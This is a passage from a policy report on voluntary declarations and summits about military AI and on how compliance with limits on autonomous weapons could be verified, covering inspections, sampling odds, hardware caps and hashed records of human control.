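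### Declarations and summits

While the Geneva talks went on, governments made voluntary promises about military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The Declaration covers all military uses of AI, including software such as Maven that proposes targets to people, while the Geneva text covers only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. States that endorse the Declaration should have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems rigorously, define their uses explicitly and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Declaration does not ban any weapon or require a person to approve an attack. Much of it resembles the Pentagon's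 Directive 3000.09, so it added little to what American policy already required.

A series of summits on responsible military AI had an even broader agenda and less lasting support. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

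Voluntary texts can still be useful, because governments can agree on them quickly and an army that wants to test its software properly can borrow good practice from them. But a government does not break the law by ignoring one, and none of these texts provides for outside checks on whether signatories keep their promises.

### How anyone could verify compliance

Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person's approval to attack, so limits on autonomous weapons are harder to verify than limits on warships or missile silos, which can be counted. To keep governments from exploiting this difficulty with labels, the expert group's chair recorded that the group's definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function. A manufacturer therefore could not exempt a drone by describing its autonomous mode as a backup. However, a software update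 can add the capability in minutes, and another can remove it before an inspection.

The Convention has no inspectors. The December draft left investigations to each state and encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily. Brazil submitted a paper on confidence-building measures in 2025 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Such measures usually consist of exchanging information or visits. They can reassure governments that already mean to comply, but a government that wants to cheat can choose what to disclose.

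Inspecting the software would reveal more, but governments fear that it would expose their weapons' weaknesses to enemies. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Even with full access, inspectors could miss banned software. Suppose a country has 10,000 drones and inspectors examine 60 at random. If 5 per cent carry banned software, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If only 0.5 per cent carry it, which is still 50 drones, the chance is about 26 per cent. Inspectors would also have to recognise the banned function in software trained on examples, and the country could install a different version the next day.

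Limits on hardware would be easier to check than limits on software. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour with a 30-minute battery cannot attack anything more than 30 kilometres away, whatever its software does. A treaty could cap the endurance of weapons that can select their own targets. But inspectors would still need to identify those weapons, unless the cap also covered remotely piloted drones, which few armies would accept. A mechanic could also get around the cap by fitting a larger battery.

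The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep evidence of human control over each attack. The weapon system would record what the operator saw and did. The state would keep the record secret but send an international body its hash, a short code calculated from the record that would change if anyone altered it. If another government alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the state could show the record to investigators, who would recalculate the hash and check it against the one sent earlier.

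This would protect secrets much better than handing over source code, and it tests how people used the weapon rather than what the weapon could do. But a matching code proves only that nobody has changed the record since the state submitted the code. The record could have been false from the start. A state could also withhold the code for an attack it meant to deny, and a weapon that had lost its radio link might be destroyed along with its data. If an accurate record showed an operator approving a target after two seconds, investigators could call that a violation only if the treaty set a minimum time for review.
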